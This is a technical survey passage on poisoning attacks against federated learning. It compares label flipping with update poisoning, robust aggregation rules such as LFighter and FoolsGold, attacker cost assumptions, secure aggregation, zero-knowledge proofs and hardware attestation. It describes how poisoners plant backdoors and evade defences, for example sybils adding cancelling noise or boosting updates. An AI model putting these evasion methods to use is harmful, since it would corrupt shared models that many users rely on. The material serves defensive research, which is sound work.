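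In the single-class setting, the malicious client holds every example of its digit. Even if the server identified and removed that client, the model would be trained on only nine of the ten digits. No aggregation rule can recover the missing digit, so the rules differ only in how many of the other nine the model fails to learn.

A finer comparison varied the heterogeneity of the data, with a smaller Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ meaning more heterogeneous data. The table gives the two-layer network's accuracy on MNIST when the malicious client flipped all its labels, except in the last column, where it flipped none.

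| Rule | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.03$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.01$, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.2% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 94.6% |
| Centred clipping | 94.0% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
| FABA | 94.1% | 94.3% | 74.4% | 77.3% | 86.8% |
| LFighter | 94.3% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 81.6% | 86.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 92.7% | 80.5% | 75.1% | 72.6% | 80.1% |

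Against a client that flips all its labels, averaging wins only at the most extreme setting. At $\alpha = 0.03$, LFighter beats it by almost 11 percentage points. Averaging does better against weaker attacks. At $\alpha = 0.05$, for instance, it is the best rule until the client flips more than 60% of its labels.

As the last column shows, averaging lost 9.5 points to label flipping at $\alpha = 0.01$, at least as much as any other rule. The trimmed mean lost 7.5 points and LFighter 5.2. Averaging still finished first because it started higher. Its advantage in this experiment came from not discarding honest clients, although the paper's title calls averaging "more robust".

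Some rules also did better as the attack got stronger. At $\alpha = 0.03$, LFighter's accuracy was 83.1% when the malicious client flipped 80% of its labels and 94.0% when it flipped all of them. The server was probably discarding honest clients until the malicious one flipped enough labels to become the most unusual. If so, an attacker could do more harm by leaving a fifth of the labels correct.

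The limit on $A$ applies even if an attacker carefully chooses which labels to flip, as in the optimised attack of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi. However, their experiments gave all clients similar data, the setting where averaging has the least advantage over a robust rule.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A robust rule can lose accuracy even without an attack. Suppose ten clients each hold images of a different digit, and a certain pixel is dark in 7s and blank in all other digits. In softmax regression, only the client with the 7s will change the weight that connects this pixel to the class "7". If it submits a change of 0.9 and the other nine submit 0, the average is 0.09. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values, so under either of these rules the model can't learn from that pixel.

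Yang et al. (2025) show in *On the Tension Between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that this is a general problem. They prove lower bounds on how quickly training converges with robust rules, and find a similar conflict in convergence between robustness and performance without an attack.

Rules that filter whole updates have the same weakness. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, a 2018 paper, reports that Multi-Krum removed honest clients when their updates varied a lot and the malicious updates were close together. This happened even though the server knew exactly how many clients were malicious. Krum also excluded unusual honest clients in Wang and colleagues' edge-case experiments.

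*Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested existing robust rules on MNIST with 20 clients, five of which relabelled 5s as 8s. The rules worked when the data were evenly distributed but failed when they weren't. The paper proposes giving the server a clean dataset with equal numbers of each class. The server checks which classes the shared model gets wrong and keeps the clients whose own models do best on those classes. This might identify clients that mislabel 5s, but honest clients with no 5s would tend to score badly too.

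Averaging also keeps the contribution of a malicious client that stamps a backdoor trigger on its images, just as it keeps that of the client with the 7s in the pixel example. Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when data are very heterogeneous and attackers can only change labels, but that advice doesn't carry over to trigger poisoning. A robust rule isn't necessarily safer, though, as the trimmed mean's results in Dao and colleagues' benchmark showed.

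### Later tests of the result

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with no server, where each client combines its model with its neighbours' models. The error of a weighted average is still of order $\delta^2A^2$, whatever the shape of the network. When $A$ and $\xi$ are similar, the error of the best robust rules in a broad class is of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest fraction of malicious clients in any honest client's neighbourhood.

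This helps averaging because a few malicious clients can dominate one neighbourhood without being a large share of the network. In one test, only one client in ten was malicious, but it made up a third of some neighbourhoods. The robust rules did better than averaging when data was evenly distributed, but when each client held different classes, averaging was best and the trimmed mean and FABA lost a great deal of accuracy. LFighter also failed badly in a network where removing the malicious client would have disconnected the honest clients from one another. The tests again covered only untargeted attacks, and the study shares authors with the original paper, so it is an extension rather than an independent check.

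*SecureDyn-FL* (2026), which presents a defence for detecting intrusions in networks of connected devices, reports that plain averaging sometimes came close to the accuracy of more robust methods, but fell well behind the new defence as attacks grew stronger or data more heterogeneous. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, who never claimed that heterogeneity makes averaging safe. In their experiments, LFighter performed far better than averaging at several levels of heterogeneity.

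### LFighter

General robust rules compare whole updates or treat every parameter alike, but flipping one class to another mainly affects two rows of the output layer. In an experiment by Jebreel and colleagues, one client trained a network with 11 million parameters on correct labels, then again with all its cats relabelled as dogs. The two complete updates were almost identical in length and only 0.41 degrees apart. For the weights leading to the "cat" and "dog" outputs, the angle was 115 degrees, and the poisoned gradient was nearly three times as long as the clean one.

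Their defence, which later papers call LFighter, therefore ignores most of the update:

1. The server takes each client's output-layer gradients and adds up their lengths over all clients, separately for each class.
2. It treats the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target of the attack.
3. It sorts the clients into two clusters according to their gradients for those two classes.
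4. It scores each cluster by its share of the clients and by how widely its gradients are spread, and discards the cluster with the lower score. This tends to be the smaller or denser one, because malicious clients with the same aim submit similar gradients.
5. It averages the complete updates of the remaining clients.

The tests used class confusion, with up to half the clients maliciously relabelling 7s as 1s, dogs as cats, or positive film reviews as negative. LFighter kept source-class accuracy high in all of them, including a CIFAR-10 test with moderately uneven data in which every other method did worse. It also kept training steady. With 40% malicious clients and evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, the standard deviation of source-class accuracy during training was 14% of its mean under LFighter, 26% under plain averaging and 125% under Multi-Krum.

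The two-cluster method discards a cluster in every round, even if no client is malicious. The remaining clients make up for the loss when all clients have similar data, but otherwise the discarded clients may be the only ones with a certain class. This probably explains why LFighter reached only 86.8% in Peng and colleagues' most uneven setting even when no labels were flipped.

Jebreel and colleagues have a separate procedure for clients that each hold one class. It forms as many clusters as the data suggest and discards any client that fits in none. If two clusters both point most strongly to the same class, it discards the smaller. This worked in a federation of 100 clients where ten held 7s and ten held 1s, as long as there were fewer attackers than honest clients holding 1s. But the procedure needs several clients per class. In a federation of ten clients with one digit each, it could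 find no cluster for any honest client and discard them all.

The same tests show why a low attack success rate isn't enough to call a rule robust. With one class per client, the median kept the rate at 0% in most runs but did badly on other measures, such as overall or source-class accuracy. If the attack aims to have 7s classified as 1s, for example, the rate can be low because the model misclassifies nearly all 7s as other digits.

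### FoolsGold

FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates are too similar, rather than too unusual. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) presented it as a defense against an attacker who creates many fake clients, known as sybils. If the sybils all push the model to read 1s as 7s, their updates should point in the same direction, while updates from honest clients with different data should point in different directions.

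The server sums each client's updates over past rounds and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of sums, using mainly the output layer. A client's provisional weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. The server rescales these weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes each rescaled weight $\alpha$ towards 0 or 1 with the function $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + 0.5$ and clips the result to that range.

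Suppose two fake clients have a similarity of 0.9, and no honest client has a similarity above 0.2 with anyone. The fakes get a provisional weight of 0.1 and the honest clients at least 0.8. Even if 0.8 is the largest weight, rescaling gives the fakes only 0.125. The function turns this into −1.4, so their final weight is 0. (A further step, which reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble a fake one, doesn't change this.)

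FoolsGold requires neither the number of malicious clients nor an honest majority. With ten honest clients and five fakes that flipped labels, at most 1% of source-class images were classified as the target class, however the researchers divided the data. It also withstood 990 fakes against ten honest clients. The paper reports that FoolsGold did better than Multi-Krum against backdoors, a goal on which few defences here have evidence. It can't stop a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble, and in one such test it penalised an honest client by mistake. The paper suggests combining it with Multi-Krum to cover that case.

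Jebreel and colleagues got much worse results with FoolsGold. On evenly distributed MNIST data with 100 clients, label flipping succeeded almost every time, because the honest clients' updates were so alike that the server penalised them. FoolsGold also did poorly when each client held one class, because heterogeneity helps this defence only if honest clients all differ from one another. Jebreel and colleagues gave each attacked class to ten clients, and FoolsGold treated these groups as fakes. In the 2018 experiments with one class per client, each class belonged to a single honest client, so no two honest clients were alike.

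### Defences that depend on the client's software

Defences against flipped labels often rely on the client following the prescribed training, so they may fail against a client that writes its own update. The FoolsGold paper tested this directly. Changing the mix of data on the fake clients didn't get past the defence. But two fake clients with malicious updates $a_1$ and $a_2$ can agree on a random vector $\zeta$ and submit

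$$v_1 = a_1 + \zeta, \qquad v_2 = a_2 - \zeta$$

The noise makes the updates look different and cancels out when the server adds them. This attack succeeded when the server compared all the model's parameters but failed when it compared only the most important 10% or fewer, though comparing too few made honest clients look as if they were colluding. Fake clients could still evade the defense by submitting a malicious update only when their past updates were sufficiently dissimilar, but under a strict similarity limit they had to outnumber the honest clients opposing them by at least ten to one.

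LFighter has a similar gap, at least in principle. It examines only output-layer gradients, so an update poisoner could submit ordinary values there and put a backdoor in earlier layers. Jebreel and colleagues left backdoors to future work. *AntiFLipper* relies on clients reporting their own accuracy truthfully, and on mislabelled data lowering it. A person who only mislabels photographs can't falsify the report, but an attacker who controls the software can send any number.

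Newer defences still focus on flipped labels. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes two of them. FLGT compares clients' last-layer updates to decide which clients to trust, then rescales suspicious updates. FLAURA combines trust scores with exclusion, because some poisoned updates evade softer defences when data are heterogeneous.

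## Does easier access make up for weaker influence in deployed systems?

Most of the comparisons so far gave both attackers similar numbers of clients. In a deployed system, a data poisoner may well have more, because feeding bad examples to an app requires much less access than altering its training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues focused on this difference in their 2021 study and concluded that, at realistic numbers of malicious clients, neither attacker does much harm to a model's general accuracy.

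### What access costs

An attacker could poison updates from phones by buying devices at about $25 each and removing their security restrictions, renting a botnet, or compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade antimalware services and Android's checks for tampered devices, and pay engineers to keep updating the attack code as the app's training tasks change. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker with this much access could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker might reach a large share of clients, but would probably control the server too.

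They therefore assume that a data poisoner can control at most about 0.1% of all clients, and an update poisoner at most about 0.01%. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has roughly a billion installations, that would be a million phones for the data poisoner and 100,000 for the update poisoner. At $25 each, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million.

These ceilings are judgements that Shejwalkar and colleagues based on surveys and expert discussions, not on counts of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google. The group also assumed that the service keeps out fake accounts, whereas *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones, or about 17% of all clients. Even the 10% in the backdoor benchmark of Dao and colleagues is a hundred times the ceiling for data poisoning and a thousand times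 the ceiling for update poisoning.

If the ratio between the ceilings is right, easier access gives a data poisoner ten times as many clients. Whether that is enough depends on the aggregation rule. Under plain averaging, an update poisoner can cancel this advantage by scaling up its updates tenfold. In the 2018 word-prediction tests, data poisoning needed 50 or 250 times as many clients as model replacement. Clipping reduces the gap in influence per client. In the earlier two-parameter example, an update poisoner had at most 2.2 times the influence of a label flipper, so ten label flippers would easily outweigh one update poisoner.

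### Accuracy losses at the assumed ceilings

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits, split among 34,000 clients), CIFAR-10 (1,000 clients) and Purchase (shopping records, 5,000 clients). The server selected 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the others.

The data poisoner pooled the data of all its clients and flipped the labels. It also added noise to the features to obtain more examples, so the attack was not pure label flipping. The update poisoner trained the model to increase its loss, then scaled the resulting update to do as much damage as possible under the aggregation rule. Against plain averaging, it could multiply the update by as much as $10^{20}$.

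The paper's introduction gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

On these figures, easier access did not make up for weaker influence, because the update poisoner did more damage on every dataset even with a tenth as many clients. But the paper's results section reverses the order for FEMNIST, giving losses of about 5 percentage points from data poisoning and 2 from update poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues' accepted manuscript for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy contains the same contradiction. The figures for the other two datasets agree with the introduction, although a nine-point loss on Purchase is hard to reconcile with the paper's description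 of the losses as very low.

The way they measured accuracy also makes plain averaging look better than it is. They recorded the best accuracy the model reached in any round, and they acknowledge that a single boosted update stops the model from learning anything further. With 0.01% of clients compromised and 50 selected per round, the chance that at least one compromised client takes part during the 500 rounds of FEMNIST training is about 92%. In most such runs, the final model would therefore be useless, and the recorded accuracy would be the best it had reached before the attack. A server that noticed the collapse could restore an earlier model, but it would have to stop the attacker from repeating the attack.

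The standard CIFAR-10 set-up has 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of that is a tenth of a client, so the figure in the table can't refer to a fixed group of compromised clients in that set-up.

The case for safety is much stronger with a robust aggregation rule. At the assumed ceilings, neither attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point under norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a longer test, update poisoners controlled 0.1% of clients for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points under clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues still recommend clipping because it needs little computation. The computation grows in proportion to the number of clients in a round, while Multi-Krum's grows with the square of that number, and real systems may select up to 5,000 clients at once.

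### Client sampling and dataset caps

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of the protection to client sampling. If a fraction $M$ of a large population is malicious and the server selects $n$ clients, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is about

$$1 - (1 - M)^n$$

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) gives the exact hypergeometric distribution of the number of malicious clients in a round. With 50 clients per round, at least one data poisoner appears in about one round in 20 at the 0.1% ceiling, and at least one update poisoner appears in about one round in 200 at the 0.01% ceiling. With 5,000 clients per round, these chances rise to 99% and 39%.

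Larger rounds help an attacker whose single boosted update can wreck the model, but they don't help a data poisoner much because its average share of the updates stays at 0.1%. The tests used only 25 to 50 clients per round by default, so they probably understate the danger to a large deployment that uses plain averaging.

Limiting the size of each client's dataset works specifically against data poisoning. In the FEMNIST tests, an honest client had about 20 examples and made five passes over them in batches of ten, for a total of ten training steps. A malicious client with 20,000 examples took 10,000 steps, so it could move its local model much further. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the honest average a realistic maximum, since phones have little time to train in each round. With such a limit, they found that data poisoning had a negligible effect under robust rules, while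 its effect under plain averaging depended on the dataset.

On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the losses were reportedly negligible even when malicious clients used datasets 1,000 times the honest average size, as long as no more than 1% of clients were malicious. The main tests used datasets of that size, so the 2-point loss from data poisoning on FEMNIST is more believable than the 5-point one.

Training examples stay on the client, so the server can't count them, and the client's software has to enforce any limit on their number. An attacker who poisons only the data leaves that software intact and is bound by the limit, but one who poisons updates directly can bypass it. A limit is also less likely to prevent a backdoor, which may need few examples: the attacker in the 2018 green-car experiment had 27 pictures.

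### Federations of institutions

Banks or hospitals that train a model together form a much smaller federation, usually of no more than 100 clients, all of which take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider update poisoning impractical here, because an attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there. The institutions have also signed contracts, so one that cheated would risk legal action.

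They therefore tested a weaker attack, in which malicious customers supply bad data to honest institutions. In a federation of 50 institutions, the bad data did not affect general accuracy even under plain averaging, whether the malicious customers were spread out or concentrated in a few institutions. An institution could also inspect its customers' data and remove wrong labels, which nobody can do for data that stays on a phone.

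The argument against update poisoning relies on contracts and good security, so it does not hold if an institution is itself malicious. If one hospital in a federation of ten is malicious, it makes up 10% of all clients, a thousand times the ceiling for update poisoning on phones, and it takes part in every round. The backdoor experiments with 10% malicious clients are quite relevant to such a federation, although they are unrealistic for a phone keyboard.

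### Do the conclusions extend to backdoors?

An accuracy loss of less than one point doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't need to lower accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues write in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although label flipping meant to lower general accuracy has no effect even on an unprotected system.

Client sampling is also weaker protection against backdoors. At the 0.1% ceiling with 50 clients per round, poisoned updates arrive about 20 rounds apart, and several of the backdoors described earlier lasted longer than that without further poisoning. If honest clients have no examples that contradict the backdoor, the effects of even rare poisoned updates may accumulate.

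There is little direct evidence at these malicious fractions. Model replacement succeeded at about 0.01% in 2018, but against a server with no defence. The rare-input backdoors that got past clipping in 2020 made up about 1% of all updates, ten times the 0.1% ceiling for data poisoning. *DOPA* (2025) reports success rates of 70–100% in most scenarios for attackers who control very few clients, sometimes only one. However, one client can be a large share of a small federation, so these results don't show what one phone in 10,000 could do. It is still unknown whether a data poisoner with 0.1% of clients can plant a lasting backdoor when the server clips updates.

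### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

The robust rules in these tests require access to each client's update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates because they can reveal private data. In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates 3, 5 and −1. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share −25. A sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, B sends 5 − 40 − 25 = −60, and C sends −1 − 17 + 25 = 7. The server learns that the total is 7, which is the correct sum, but none of the three numbers it received reveals an update. (Real systems do this with modular arithmetic and use extra secret shares to recover if a client disconnects.)

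*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and does not stop clients from submitting malicious updates. The masks would still have cancelled if B had submitted 5,000 instead of 5. Because the server can't see individual updates, it can't clip B's update by length, sort the clients' values to find a median, or measure the distances that Krum needs. Unless the designers add other checks, the server can use only plain averaging, the rule under which boosting is most effective.

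In principle, a server can compute a robust rule on hidden values, but doing so takes a lot of computation. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation must follow the same steps whatever the data, since steps that varied would reveal something about the values. Even comparing two numbers this way takes a fair amount of computation, and sorting requires many comparisons. The paper's system lets outsiders check that the server excluded outliers correctly, but the server can read every update.

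*SLVR* (2025) reduces the work by having several parties jointly compute one hidden length per client. They compare each length with a multiple of the median, which requires sorting one number per client instead of one per client for every parameter. They also test each client's model on other clients' validation data, which may catch an attack on general accuracy but would usually miss a backdoor.

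### Proving that an update is short

Another solution is to make each client prove that its hidden update is within a limit. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the server that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, combine such proofs with secure aggregation:

1. Each client encrypts its update and sends it to the server, with proofs that the encryption is correct, that no entry is too large and that the whole update is not too long.
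2. The client splits its decryption key among a committee of other clients.
3. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and adds up the remaining encrypted updates.
4. The committee combines its shares of the keys so that the server can decrypt the total but no single update.

With Armadillo, a client needs 1.1 seconds of computation on a recent Apple chip and sends 166 kilobytes for an update with about 1,000 parameters. For about 16,000 parameters, it needs 15 seconds and sends 660 kilobytes. In simulations with 1,000 clients, the whole process took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for the earlier system ACORN-robust. Armadillo was faster mainly because it needs three rounds of communication instead of nine to 13.

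Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models. If computation time kept growing in proportion to model size, each client would need about 40 minutes per training round for the 2.7-million-parameter image classifier of 2018.

Armadillo guarantees that malicious clients can affect the total only by misreporting their updates within the permitted range. Like clipping, this removes most of the benefit of boosting. An update poisoner can still choose any direction, so a norm proof doesn't limit them to what a data poisoner could do. It also doesn't stop label flipping that produces an update of ordinary length.

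### Attesting the training

To stop a malicious client from also controlling the direction of its update, the server has to verify that the update came from the prescribed training. Trusted hardware can provide evidence of this. A processor with an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the device can't tamper with, produces an attestation report. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the report typically includes a hash of the running code and a signature made with a key that the manufacturer endorses. The server can check both remotely.

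An enclave on the server can inspect individual updates and apply a robust aggregation rule while hiding the updates from the server's operator. This restores defences that secure aggregation would block, but places no new limits on what clients submit. Limiting what they submit requires attestation that covers the client's own training.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues built such a system, Sentinel, in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025). A recorder in the client's trusted hardware logs the training program's execution path and monitors its important variables. The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset become read-only before training starts. The server checks that gradients came from backpropagation and that the optimiser changed the weights, and rejects the update if any check fails. Each report includes a fresh challenge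 from the server, so a client can't reuse an old report.

On Raspberry Pi computers, recording lengthened training by 9–20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server verified each report in under seven milliseconds. In backdoor tests, malicious clients either redirected the program to a malicious optimiser or replaced the finished update. With verification, the attack success rate was 0% in all eight settings, compared with 8–71% under plain averaging and 98–100% under Krum, the rule that the attack was designed to defeat.

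The perfect score is less surprising because both attacks broke exactly the rules that Sentinel enforces. Sentinel also relies on the hardware and on the privileged software that controls the device's memory, and it doesn't fully protect against someone with physical access. That is a serious limitation for phones, whose owners may be the attackers.

If the hardware is secure, Sentinel limits an update poisoner to poisoning data. Breaking into the training software then gains an attacker little, and data poisoning's easier access becomes the more important advantage. But an attacker that can read the shared model and load a new dataset before each round could still tailor its examples to the current model, as Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker did.

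### Proving the training

A proof of correct training aims for the same result without trusted hardware. Under the definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models built from decision trees, anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset $D$ on which the prescribed algorithm outputs the submitted model. For a federated client, this would rule out every update that no dataset could produce. If the client also had to commit to one dataset for all rounds, it could no longer change its examples in response to the model.

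Proving that a neural network was trained correctly still takes far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. A client that makes two passes over 50 images in batches of eight takes 14 steps, so at that rate its proof would take three and a half hours per round. The paper also reports that a related proof, for training with differential privacy, takes around 100 hours even on CIFAR-10.

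Proof systems that need less computation prove weaker claims. Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished language model performs on text that an auditor selects after the developer has committed to the model. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove, regardless of how long training took. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), a client takes about half a second to prove that a small MNIST model's loss is below a threshold. Neither proof shows how the model was trained, so an update poisoner can pass by submitting a backdoored model that performs well on ordinary data.

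The choice of test data matters too. *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) has each client prove its model's loss on its own private test data. This avoids exposing the data, but a malicious client could mislabel its test examples the same way as its training examples, and its poisoned model would then score well. Letting an auditor choose the data, as Liang and colleagues do, prevents this, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to test for it.

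### Why no proof covers the labels

A client that labels a car as a bird and then trains exactly as prescribed can produce an update small enough to pass a norm proof. Sentinel would confirm that the client used the right program and settings and that the dataset never changed during training. A proof of training would also succeed, because the client does know a dataset that produces the model. Each check verifies a computation on the data the client supplies, but doesn't establish whether the labels in that data are correct.

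A system could require a trusted person or device to sign each label before training, but the labels would then be only as reliable as the signer. Signing would not help with a next-word predictor, because its labels are the words users type, and a malicious user can type anything.
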